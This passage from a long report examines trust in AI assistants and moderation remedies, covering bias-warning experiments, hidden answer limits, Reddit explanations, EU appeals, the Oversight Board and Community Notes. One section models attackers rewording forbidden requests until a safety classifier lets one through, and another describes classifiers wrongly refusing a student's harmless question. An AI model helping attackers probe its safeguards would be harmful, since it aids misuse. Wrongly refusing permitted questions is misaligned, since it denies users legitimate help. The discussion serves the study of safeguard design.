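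Donald Trump returned to office between the two surveys and embraced the industry, which may explain much of this. Anthropic, which angered his administration by refusing to lift some of its safeguards, had a gap of only one point. If confidence in AI companies depends this much on who is in power, a change of president could reverse it even if assistants keep answering the same way.

### What an accusation of bias does

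*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) asked about bias directly and also tested what happens when people hear that an assistant is biased. The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their prediction before collecting data. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT over three rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

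Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. The first group saw no message. The second read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The third read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning along with facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

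People rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. Agreement fell by an average of 1.20 points in the group that saw no message, 0.93 in the group that read the basic warning and 0.86 in the group that also read about Altman. The basic warning therefore cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 23%, and the stronger one cut it by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%). Of the people who saw no message, 34.4% abandoned the belief altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger warning. The general notice had no clear effect.

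ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so the difference began with what people believed about it. Those who saw the stronger warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more. Afterwards they were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, and their trust in chatbots was slightly lower, by a tenth of a standard deviation. Republicans who saw no message were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, but the effects of the warnings did not differ significantly between the two parties.

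The researchers used only true statements about Altman, but his donations are not evidence that ChatGPT was wrong about rent control. An accusation can evidently reduce an assistant's influence without evidence that its answers are slanted. The result comes from one short conversation with one model, immediately after the warning. Most assistants also don't try to change people's minds unless asked. The experiment didn't test how people react when they learn that a company has secretly changed its assistant's answers.

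Suspicion can be useful if the assistant really is slanted. University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from an ordinary version of ChatGPT or one with a liberal or conservative bias. Members of both parties who used a biased version leaned towards its side. A warning might have protected these people, but in the economics experiment a warning helped people hold on to beliefs that most economists think are wrong. Users can't easily tell which of these situations they are in, and only 20% of Americans told AP-NORC that it is easy to verify whether AI information is accurate.

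### Private answers and missing complainants

When Twitter left some accounts out of its search suggestions, anyone could type in the names and see that they were missing. Similar omissions by an assistant are harder to spot because each answer appears on one person's screen. Two people rarely ask the same question in the same words, and if their answers differ, the assistant's memory of each of them could explain the difference.

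Answers also vary by chance, as the repeated tests with Wikipedia pages showed. If a company secretly made some answers worse, a user could ask again, get a good answer and conclude that the first one was bad luck.

An assistant's answer also doesn't demote an author who would then have a reason to investigate, as Danny Mekić did when X restricted his account. Some outsiders do have a stake in the answers, such as a news site that loses visitors when assistants stop citing it. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) mentions a Minnesota solar contractor who sued over false AI reports that his business faced accusations of deceptive sales. He could read the false statement, but a site owner can't see the answers that leave the site out.

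Researchers are better placed than users to detect interventions. They can't look at a stranger's social media feed, but they can ask an assistant the same question hundreds of times and count the refusals. This method works for an intervention that affects everyone, but less well if a company singles out certain customers, because the researchers' test accounts would get the ordinary answers.

### Who is responsible for the words

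An AI company can't say that it only hosts what its assistant writes. Carozza and Nossel, who both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, point out that moderation is mainly about what users may post, while disputes about assistants are about what the company's own product tells them. When people objected to Grok's remarks in 2025, xAI couldn't blame a user, though it could blame an employee or an instruction.

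The difference also matters in court. A US law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for users' posts, but according to Carozza and Nossel, legal experts largely agree that AI models will have no similar protection. Companies have other defences. When the family of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, the company invoked the First Amendment.

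Legal responsibility is a weak check on slant, though. A business can sue over a false statement that damages it, but a true answer that leaves out half the argument would rarely give anyone grounds to sue. The threat of lawsuits could even lead companies to shape more answers without users knowing, since fear of liability gives them a reason to filter more.

AI companies also have fewer detailed rules for critics to hold them to. Carozza and Nossel found in late 2025 that Meta's use policy for its AI was just over three pages long, compared with roughly 80 pages of standards for its social networks. OpenAI's usage guidelines were just over 1,000 words, though that count is a little unfair to OpenAI because it also publishes the much longer Model Spec.

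### How easily users can leave

Assistants lack the network effects that kept people on Facebook, since an assistant works just as well if none of the user's friends have an account. Many people use more than one. In Pew's February survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These shares total 116%, but only 49% of adults used any chatbot, so the average user used more than two. Simon and colleagues also found that weekly users in the countries they surveyed used about two.

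An AI company that loses its users' trust could also lose the users, so it has a stronger commercial reason to explain itself than Facebook had. Users can also ask two assistants the same question. If the answers differ, users have a reason to check further, though the difference doesn't show whether either company interfered, or which one.

Switching assistants is becoming harder in some ways. An assistant that remembers months of conversations is more useful than a new one that knows nothing about the user. Employers often choose the tools their staff use, and 38% of working Americans use chatbots for tasks at work. A programmer whose company has built its systems around one model can't replace it alone. People who read AI summaries in search results haven't chosen an assistant, and to avoid it they would have to change search engines or ignore the summaries. These ties are all weaker than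 the network of friends and relatives that keeps people on a social platform, but companies have good reason to strengthen them.

### How one poor answer becomes suspicion

A user who gets a poor answer has to guess whether the model simply failed or the company interfered. Suppose that a model gives a poor answer 5% of the time normally and 90% of the time when the company intervenes. These two figures are assumptions, chosen for illustration. If *r* is the share of requests that the company interferes with, the chance that a poor answer was tampered with is:

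P(tampered | poor) = 0.9*r* / (0.9*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*))

Anthropic estimates that Claude Fable 5's hidden limits affect 0.03% of requests. At that rate, the company would interfere with 30 of every 100,000 requests and spoil the answers to 27 of them. The other 99,970 requests would produce about 4,999 poor answers without any interference, so the company would be responsible for only about 0.5% of the 5,026 poor answers.

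A user who assumes the company interferes with 5% of requests would, by the same calculation, attribute 4,500 of 9,250 poor answers to the company, or about 49%. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 90, though both follow correctly from the same poor answer.

The poor answer multiplies the odds of tampering by 18 (0.9 divided by 0.05), whatever the user believed before. A second, unrelated poor answer would multiply them by 18 again. If the company tampered with either both requests or neither, the chance that it tampered with both would then be about 9% for a user who started from 0.03% and 94% for one who started from 5%. In practice, a model that fails on one hard question is likely to fail on the next one about the same subject, so a user who treats these failures as independent evidence will become too suspicious.

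Secrecy prevents the user from checking the 5%. If the company announced every intervention, the user could count the notices. Without notices, the only evidence is the overall rate of poor answers, which would be about 5% if the company's estimate were right and 9% if the user's were. Someone who graded a few hundred answers could probably tell those rates apart, but only if they already knew how often the model fails without intervention, and users have no unaltered copy of the model to test. Even a company that publishes an honest estimate is therefore asking people to believe it when they have just learned that it hides things from them.

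Even a correct average can mislead the people an intervention targets. Anthropic expected most of the affected requests to come from fewer than one organisation in 1,000. Suppose exactly one in 1,000 sent all of them. If those organisations were of average size, they would send 0.1% of all requests, and the company would interfere with 30% of theirs. If each sent ten times the average number of requests, it would interfere with 3%.

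| Requests affected | Chance that a poor answer was tampered with |
|---|---|
| 0.03%, the average for all users | 0.5% |
| 3%, in targeted organisations that are heavy users | 36% |
| 30%, in targeted organisations of average size | 89% |

The chance would be close to zero for a novelist, but an engineer who trains large models could reasonably suspect the company after one poor answer, even if they accepted its published average.

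## Notice, explanation and appeal as remedies

If an engineer suspects that an AI company has intervened, a notice would tell them only whether it had. An explanation adds the reason for a decision, and an appeal offers a way to get it changed. Social media companies and regulators have tried all three, hoping people would break fewer rules, think the decisions fairer and trust the company more. A remedy can achieve one of these results without the others, just as a driver who gets a speeding ticket may slow down and still think the police are corrupt.

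### What explanations change

Much of the research on explanations comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate thousands of communities and only some of them explain their removals. When the main studies began, Reddit did not automatically tell authors that a moderator had removed their post. The post also stayed visible on the author's profile, so an unexplained removal worked much like a shadowban.

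Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, wrote to people within hours after their posts were removed and analysed 907 replies. About 42% had not noticed the removal until the researchers told them. The removal seemed unfair to 60% and fair to 24%.

People who said they had received an explanation rated the removal as fairer, by roughly one point on a five-point scale (a standardised coefficient, or association measured in standard deviations, of 0.384). They also rated themselves as more likely to post again, but only by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.088). Explanations that told people something new were associated with higher fairness ratings, but whether a person or a bot sent them made no detectable difference.

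Some people whose political posts disappeared without notice decided the moderators were biased. One wrote that they "just got punished for disagreeing with the mods' personal opinions". Another did not mind the removal but wrote that "it's not ok that I didn't get informed".

The survey cannot show that explanations caused the higher ratings, because communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules or politer moderators. Also, only 8.2% of the people contacted replied. Publishing rules is no substitute for good decisions. According to the paper's abstract, people who read the guidelines were more likely to consider a removal fair, but in its regression, those who read them just before posting were less likely to. Some of these people had tried to follow the rules and lost their post anyway.

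A second 2019 study, by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, looked at behaviour rather than opinions in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Explanations for removals were associated with lower odds of later removals, according to the study's abstract as reproduced in the forum thread *Transparency in moderation really matters*. Explanations from bots did about as well as those from people. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a newer study of about 10,000 Reddit users, which also found fewer violations after a removal, especially when moderators gave reasons or guidelines.

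Such before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because someone who breaks a rule once may behave better next time without a moderator's help. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) addressed this problem by using the delay before moderators act. It compared behaviour before and after removal among users of the debating community ChangeMyView who kept commenting between breaking a rule and losing the comment. Removal reduced rule-breaking in the short term, but the study found no evidence that it caused other improvements. Moderators there usually reply to a removed comment and explain how to appeal, so most of these removals came with notice.

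Who sends a notice and how it is worded may matter too. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million moderation messages on Reddit and their recipients' later behaviour. They estimated how likely each person was to have complied, meaning that the person kept posting without repeatedly having posts removed. Compliance was highest after messages from bots, by 4.5 percentage points over individual moderators and 7.8 over shared team accounts. The researchers suggest that people take a bot's message less personally. For harmful or illegal posts, longer messages were associated with more repeat violations, whereas reasoned explanations seemed to help with formatting mistakes, which are easy to correct.

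Moderators may write at greater length to people who are already causing trouble, so the length itself may not be the cause. More than half of the bots' messages also concerned account problems, such as too low a reputation score, although the bots' advantage appeared for every type of violation. Everyone in the study had received a message, so it cannot show whether notice is better than silence. The Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues is more useful on that point because removal with notice changed what people posted and silent filtering did not.

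Public explanations also reach onlookers, unlike an assistant's notices, which only the user sees. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, found that people who had commented in threads where a moderator explained a removal went on to post more than similar users, but their posts were not significantly better.

None of these Reddit studies measured trust in Reddit itself. A user who considers a volunteer moderator's decision fair may have no opinion of the company, so the findings support claims about whether users see moderation as fair and, less firmly, about how they behave.

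### When more explanation lowered trust

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), an experiment on grading, comes closer to measuring trust. The participants, 103 people on an online course, marked one another's essays, and software adjusted the marks to allow for harsh, lenient or careless markers. Each learner received one of three messages at random: the final grade alone, the grade with a description of the adjustment, or the grade with the description and the original marks. Learners rated how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The average of these ratings gave a trust score from 0 to 6.

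| Message | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and description of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, description and original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When learners saw only their grade, disappointed learners trusted the system much less than satisfied ones. This gap disappeared when they also saw the description, but returned when the original marks were added. Kizilcec suggests that the marks either confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result.

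The description seems to have closed the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners. Trust was 0.70 points higher among disappointed learners who saw it and 0.48 points lower among satisfied ones who did, so it did not clearly raise trust overall. With about 17 people in each cell of the table, either difference could be partly due to chance.

The description also told learners that the software corrected for unfair marking. A company whose filter makes many mistakes couldn't honestly offer the same reassurance. The experiment suggests that moderation notices should explain how the company reached its decision before giving technical detail. A user who is told that a classifier scored their question 0.83 against a limit of 0.80 may just dispute the 0.03 difference.

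### Appeals that did not feel fairer

Unlike an explanation alone, an appeal can correct a mistake. It might also make people feel heard. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues surveyed 10,487 people who had broken Twitter's rules, starting from the theory that people follow rules more willingly when they think the process is fair.

Offering an appeal may not be enough to make moderation feel fair. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the designs made people see the decision as fairer or the system as more accountable or trustworthy, or made them feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the particular decision, but also to the use of automation, to inconsistent enforcement and to the whole idea of moderating content.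 An appeal form offers no way to settle those wider objections.

*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) opens with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended under its real-name policy. He had a good idea of what had gone wrong, so a clearer notice would have added little. Participants in the paper's design workshops, who came from communities with bad experiences of moderation, wanted better communication and also representation in how platforms make decisions.

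Many appeals are also as opaque as the original decision. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said TikTok's notices cite only a violation of its Community Guidelines. There is a button to appeal, but "what happens after that, you don't know".

The experiment tested how people saw the process, not how winning an appeal benefits them. Someone who gets an account back benefits even if they still distrust the company. Platforms therefore have good reason to offer appeals, but they shouldn't count on appeals to improve their reputation.

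### Reasons and outside review under EU law

The DSA turns notice, explanation and appeal into legal duties. Under Article 17, a company must give the user a statement of reasons that includes the rule and the facts behind the decision, whether it used automation, and how the user can challenge the decision. Larger platforms must also send their statements to a public database, which holds billions of them. Outsiders can count decisions by type, but they can't check whether the decisions were right because the database doesn't contain the posts.

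Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform must not decide complaints by software alone. Under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. This costs the user little or nothing, and the platform usually pays the fees if it loses. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to accept the result. Small companies are exempt from both articles.

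The European Commission reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This rate can be much higher than the platforms' overall error rate if wronged users are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 2% of the removals are mistakes. If one in ten of the wronged users appeals, and one in 500 of the others, the review body receives 2,000 justified appeals and 1,960 unjustified ones. It would overturn about half of the decisions it reviewed, although 98% of all the removals were correct. Platforms also lose some disputes by default because they did not supply the post.

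Users take only a tiny fraction of moderation decisions to outside review bodies. Many probably don't know that these bodies exist, and few would spend weeks on a dispute over one comment. Outside review is more useful to someone who has lost an account or a source of income.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 and pays for it through a trust. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can apply, and the board chooses which cases to hear. In 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, about one for every 7,500 appeals. It overturned Meta's original decision in roughly nine cases out of ten. That rate is even less representative than the EU's, because the board looks for difficult or important cases, and Meta often admits a mistake as soon as the board asks about a case.

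Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The board's wider recommendations are only advice, though Meta must respond to them publicly. By the board's own count, Meta has at least partly implemented most of them or reported progress. One such case led Meta to begin sending fuller notices about government requests. A change like that affects far more people than a ruling on a single post, so the board is more useful for improving rules than for deciding individual appeals.

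### Four responses to one harmless question

Suppose the student who asked how snake venom affects blood pressure now asks which part of the venom molecule causes this. The question is harmless, but a classifier flags it because it resembles a question about making toxins. The company could respond in four ways.

| Response | What the student sees | What the student can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Silent weakening | An ordinary-looking answer that leaves out the mechanism | Nothing in particular, unless they already suspect a problem |
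| Vague refusal | "I can't help with that" | Reword the question by guesswork, or look elsewhere |
| Refusal with a reason | A message that the safety filter for biology stopped the request | Add context, report a mistake or consult a textbook |
| Visible fallback | An answer, with a label naming the weaker model that wrote it | Use the answer, check it elsewhere or report a mistake |

Silent weakening is the worst of these for the student, who may hand in incomplete work and blame their own understanding. With even a vague refusal, the student knows to look elsewhere. The visible fallback, which Anthropic adopted for Fable's hidden limits, disrupts a harmless user's work least, if the weaker model can answer the question. If it can't, an open refusal may be better than a confident wrong answer.

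Giving a reason for a refusal helps only if the reason is true. The models that Dai and colleagues tested sometimes gave a text's length as the reason when length could not have been the problem. A company can avoid this by taking the reason from the classifier that stopped the request instead of asking the model to explain. This won't work when the refusal comes from the model's own training, because there is no separate record of which rule applied. In that case, the company can honestly tell the user only that the model declined.

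Research that Dai and colleagues review found that users generally prefer refusals that offer an explanation and an alternative. *Let Them Down Easy!*, a 2025 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, compared ways of refusing by having 480 participants judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Responses that gave general information but left out details someone could act on reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The style of the response affected participants' reactions far more than the user's reason for asking did.

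This result could mislead a company into silent weakening, which means leaving out the dangerous details without saying so. People may like such answers partly because they don't notice what is missing. The experiment measured reactions to the responses, not what users think of a company when they later discover that it has been withholding details. A company could keep most of the benefit by giving the general answer and adding a sentence to say that it has left out some detail. It would take another experiment to find out whether that sentence would greatly reduce users' goodwill.

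The Reddit research applies only partly here. It is about whether people who broke a rule behave better afterwards, but the student has broken no rule and has nothing to learn from the filter's mistake. The findings on fairness are more relevant, since Reddit users who got no explanation sometimes assumed the reason was political. A student who asks about abortion or gun laws and is refused without a reason could easily assume the same.

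### Whether notice helps attackers

Anthropic defended silent limits by arguing that people can probe a safeguard they can see. This is true, for example, when an attacker keeps rewording a forbidden request to get it past a classifier. If each version has a 2% chance of getting through, the attacker needs 50 attempts on average. If a notice appears each time the classifier catches a version, the attacker knows at once which one worked, and the whole search may take an hour.

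Without notices, the attacker has to test each answer to find out whether the company weakened it. If each test takes a day in a laboratory, the search takes 50 days instead of an hour. But if the request is for a short program, the attacker can run the program and find out in seconds, so withholding notices barely slows the attacker. The objection is therefore strong for laboratory instructions or advice on training a large model, where a subtle error might take weeks to show up, but weak where the attacker can test the answer immediately or compare it with another assistant's.

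Secrecy about the reason also adds little when an assistant refuses outright. An attacker who reads "I can't help with that" already knows that the attempt failed, and naming biology as the reason reveals little more. So the objection can sometimes justify hiding the fact that an answer was weakened, but it doesn't justify a vague refusal.

A company can also make probing harder by limiting repeated attempts. If it suspends an account after ten flagged requests, the attacker in the example has an 18% chance of succeeding before losing the account, and would need five or six accounts on average. But a biologist whose ordinary work resembles the forbidden kind could also reach ten flags, so suspended users need a way to appeal.

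Companies have several options between full notice and silence:

- **Delayed notice.** The company tells users a week later, or sends a monthly count of the requests it limited. An attacker can't use this to adjust the next attempt. The student learns of the problem too late for that week's homework but no longer has to guess how often the company interferes.
- **Reasons by category.** The notice names the subject, such as biology, but not the words that triggered the classifier. An honest user learns enough to report a mistake, and an attacker learns little about how to reword the request.
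- **Verified access.** People who prove who they are and why they need the information face fewer restrictions. This suits a hospital laboratory better than a student or an independent researcher, who may have no institution to vouch for them, and it requires users to give up some privacy.

Delayed notice suits the few cases in which an answer takes a long time to test and the possible harm is severe. For most other requests, an immediate notice that includes a category gives an attacker little help.

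### What an appeal over one answer could achieve

A platform can restore a deleted post after a successful appeal, but people usually need an AI assistant's answer within a few minutes. By the time someone has reviewed the refusal, the user will have found the information elsewhere or given up. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers little help, because it covers restrictions on material that users provide, not answers that a company's own model writes.

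The most useful appeal for a single answer would be an immediate second check. The student would press a button and add a sentence of context, and a slower, more accurate classifier would evaluate the whole conversation. Attackers would also appeal and lie about their reasons, so the second check would have to evaluate the request itself and give little weight to the stated purpose. It could still correct mistakes that a fast filter makes because it has only a fraction of a second for each message.

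Reports of mistakes can also help later users. A company learns little from one wrongly flagged question, but a thousand similar reports show where its classifier is wrong. People have less reason to report mistakes if they never hear the result, so the company could tell those who reported flagged questions about snake venom that it has since changed the filter. The appeal designs on social media did not make people feel fairly treated, so this process will probably do more to improve the filters than to make users grateful.

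A full appeal to a human reviewer makes more sense when the loss is larger. A suspended user, or one whose every message goes through extra checks, has a continuing problem that a reviewer can fix, as does a business whose product stops working because a classifier keeps blocking its customers. For paying users, the remedy could include a refund, although the sums would probably be small, judging by the $1.87 that X had to pay Danny Mekić.

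An outside body could also review a random sample of flagged requests and publish the share that were harmless. Unlike an overturn rate, that figure would not depend on who chose to complain, and would include people who never knew the company had intervened. The reviewers would have to read private conversations, some about health or politics, so the company would need to remove identifying details or ask users for permission. If it asked permission, the sample would no longer be fully random, because people with the most sensitive questions would be most likely to refuse.

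## Crowd-written notes, warning labels and user choice as remedies

Notices and appeals begin only after a company has restricted something. A platform can instead leave a post up and attach a warning or correction, or let each reader choose what to filter out. Both approaches give a company less to hide. Having outsiders write the corrections or run the filters also weakens the complaint that a company's staff decide what is true. X has taken this furthest with Community Notes.

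### How Community Notes chooses a note

Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Twitter started the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Twitter's own researchers, reports that a note at first needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". An organised group could reach that share by itself, so the company replaced the rule with an algorithm based on agreement among people who usually disagree.

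The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It then predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The last term is the product of two viewpoint factors, one for the rater and one for the note. It is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The algorithm estimates these factors from past ratings, without labels for users' politics, yet they closely match left and right. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score.

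Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. For simplicity, let μ be 0.4, assume every rater is equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and give left-leaning raters a viewpoint factor of −1 and right-leaning raters +1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 90% | 90% |
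| Note's viewpoint factor (*f*ₙ) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's own term (*i*ₙ) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the right, which matches the ratings. For note B, it gives 0.9 for both sides. Both notes would have passed the 84% rule. But the current threshold is a score above 0.4, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), so X would show only note B.

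The real algorithm estimates all these terms together from millions of ratings, and penalises large values so that a few ratings don't sway the estimates too much. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) explains that the penalty on a note's own term is five times the penalty on viewpoint factors. When either quality or shared politics could explain a note's support, the algorithm therefore tends to attribute it to politics.

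Agreement across sides seems to go together with accuracy, though it does not prove it. In one study that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite, medical professionals checked 205 notes about Covid and found 97% of them accurate.

### Labels and people who distrust fact-checkers

*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) compared community notes with plain warning labels. The researchers showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw only the posts. For the other three groups, each misleading post carried a flag from expert fact-checkers, a flag from community fact-checkers, or a real community note that explained the problem. Participants rated how misleading they found each post and how much they trusted each fact-check. The researchers put the trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

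| | Expert flag | Community flag | Community note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the fact-check | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Increase in how misleading Biden supporters found the post | 8.5 points | 6.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Increase in how misleading Trump supporters found the post | 5.5 points | 5.5 points | 8.1 points |

People trusted the community flag slightly less than the expert one, so the notes' advantage probably came from their explanations rather than from being written by the crowd. The experiment didn't test explanations written by experts, which might have done just as well. It also used only notes that X's raters had already found helpful.

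Many people distrust professional fact-checkers. Surveys cited in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) found that 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats think fact-checkers are biased. Yet expert flags made Trump supporters more doubtful of misleading posts. Party is only a rough stand-in for distrust, but research cited by Drolsbach and colleagues measured distrust directly and found that fact-checks had a smaller but still significant effect on people who distrust fact-checkers.

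A label can therefore correct readers' beliefs without winning their trust. This is a mixed result for a company worried about its reputation, because readers may still resent whoever attached the label. Crowd-written notes do not solve this problem. When a misleading post agreed with their politics, Trump supporters trusted a note only 2.3 percentage points more than an expert flag.

Labels may also lead readers to assume that unlabelled posts are accurate. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) mention this possibility in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, but their study could not test it.

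### What a note does to a post's spread

Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts on X from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared each of these with posts that had been spreading in the same way but whose proposed notes never appeared. The table shows the difference 48 hours after a note went up.

| | Change in growth after the note | Change in the post's total |
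|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

Views fell much less than reposts, so people still saw these posts but fewer chose to share them. Demotion, by contrast, cuts views without giving readers anything to judge.

Total reposts fell so little because most notes arrive late. They fell by 24.9% for the quarter of posts that got notes fastest, within 12 hours, but by 0.1% for the quarter that waited longest, at least 47 hours.

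The study by Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues covers a longer period, from October 2022 to June 2024, and reports a larger effect. Reposts fell by 61.2% after a note appeared, but by only 14.9% overall. The median note took 18.1 hours to appear, but a typical post received half of its first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours. The researchers estimate that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by 52.3%.

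Platforms can try to reach people who saw a post before it received a note. Çıtak (2025) reported that Meta had begun testing alerts for users who had interacted with a post that later received a note. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* that X was working on a similar feature in July 2026.

A correction can also make replies angrier. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the programme, cites a finding that replies to a post contained 13.2% more anger and 16% more moral outrage once a note was visible. Some of that anger may be aimed at whoever wrote the misleading post, which would not necessarily count against the notes.

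### Notes that never appear

X shows few of the notes that volunteers write. Of 437,396 notes that Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs studied, 10% reached the public. Raters can keep voting after a note appears, and 30.2% of the visible notes later disappeared, so about 7% of all the notes stayed up. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues studied 2.75 million notes up to June 2026 and found that the share rated helpful had been falling since May 2024. Most of the other notes stay hidden because they never get enough agreement, rather than because raters reject them outright.

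Notes often disappear because raters start voting along political lines once a note is public. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs found that after publication, raters who usually agreed with a note's author gave it more support, while those who usually disagreed voted against it. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear.

Some of this voting is organised. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note on a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy that was rated helpful within about three hours. The account behind the post asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its helpful status about a day later. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and another.

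The larger problem is that, by design, no correction can pass if one party's supporters believe a false claim and reject every attempt to correct it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) make this criticism in their title, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. Readers can't tell whether a post has no note because it is accurate, because nobody wrote one, or because the two sides could not agree.

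The method also produces unequal outcomes. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that the notes that pass are more often on Republicans' posts. A Republican who judges a system by how many notes each party's posts receive could still call it biased, though it would be harder to blame X's staff.

### Meta's version

Meta adopted a similar system in the United States after ending its professional fact-checking programme there. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a note does not affect people's ability to see the post. Under the old programme, Facebook could also demote a post rated false. The new system therefore intervenes less, although it does so more openly.

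Community Notes also covers different claims from professional fact-checking. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's, and that on a given day it labels twice as many posts as the fact-checkers did. Meta's programme could label more posts overall and still miss most of those AFP checked if volunteers choose different posts from professionals.

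*Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) draws on 6,519 notes from the month before the 2026 midterm elections. About a quarter were about US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not let its fact-checkers flag, but many gave opinions or unneeded context rather than fact checks. The Oversight Board has warned that delays and the small number of published notes may limit the programme's effect on misinformation.

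### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes, which human volunteers then rate like any others. X also runs its own program, which in June 2026 wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company's Community Notes team. No human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a visible note.

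Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a separate AI writer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ran it on X for three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X labels AI notes, so raters could tell which ones were AI-written. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and left-leaning raters did almost the same. Right-leaning raters scored the AI notes only about 0.01 higher. Raters also tagged the AI notes as less opinionated and better sourced.

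This is encouraging evidence that people with different politics can accept AI-written text on disputed subjects. But people on the right were indifferent, and a company that looked only at the average would miss that.

A different concern is that X's own program now chooses the posts for about half of the visible notes. Miller and colleagues stress that users, not the company or an AI, still decide which notes appear. To avoid wasting volunteers' time, the program skips posts that seem unlikely to get a successful note. On the largest list of candidates, it discarded 83% before writing anything. That may steer it away from the most divisive posts, where agreement is hardest to reach. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) points out that the six AI writers that dominate the system all belong to X. The program's code is public, so outsiders can at least study its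 choices.

### Controls and filters for the feed

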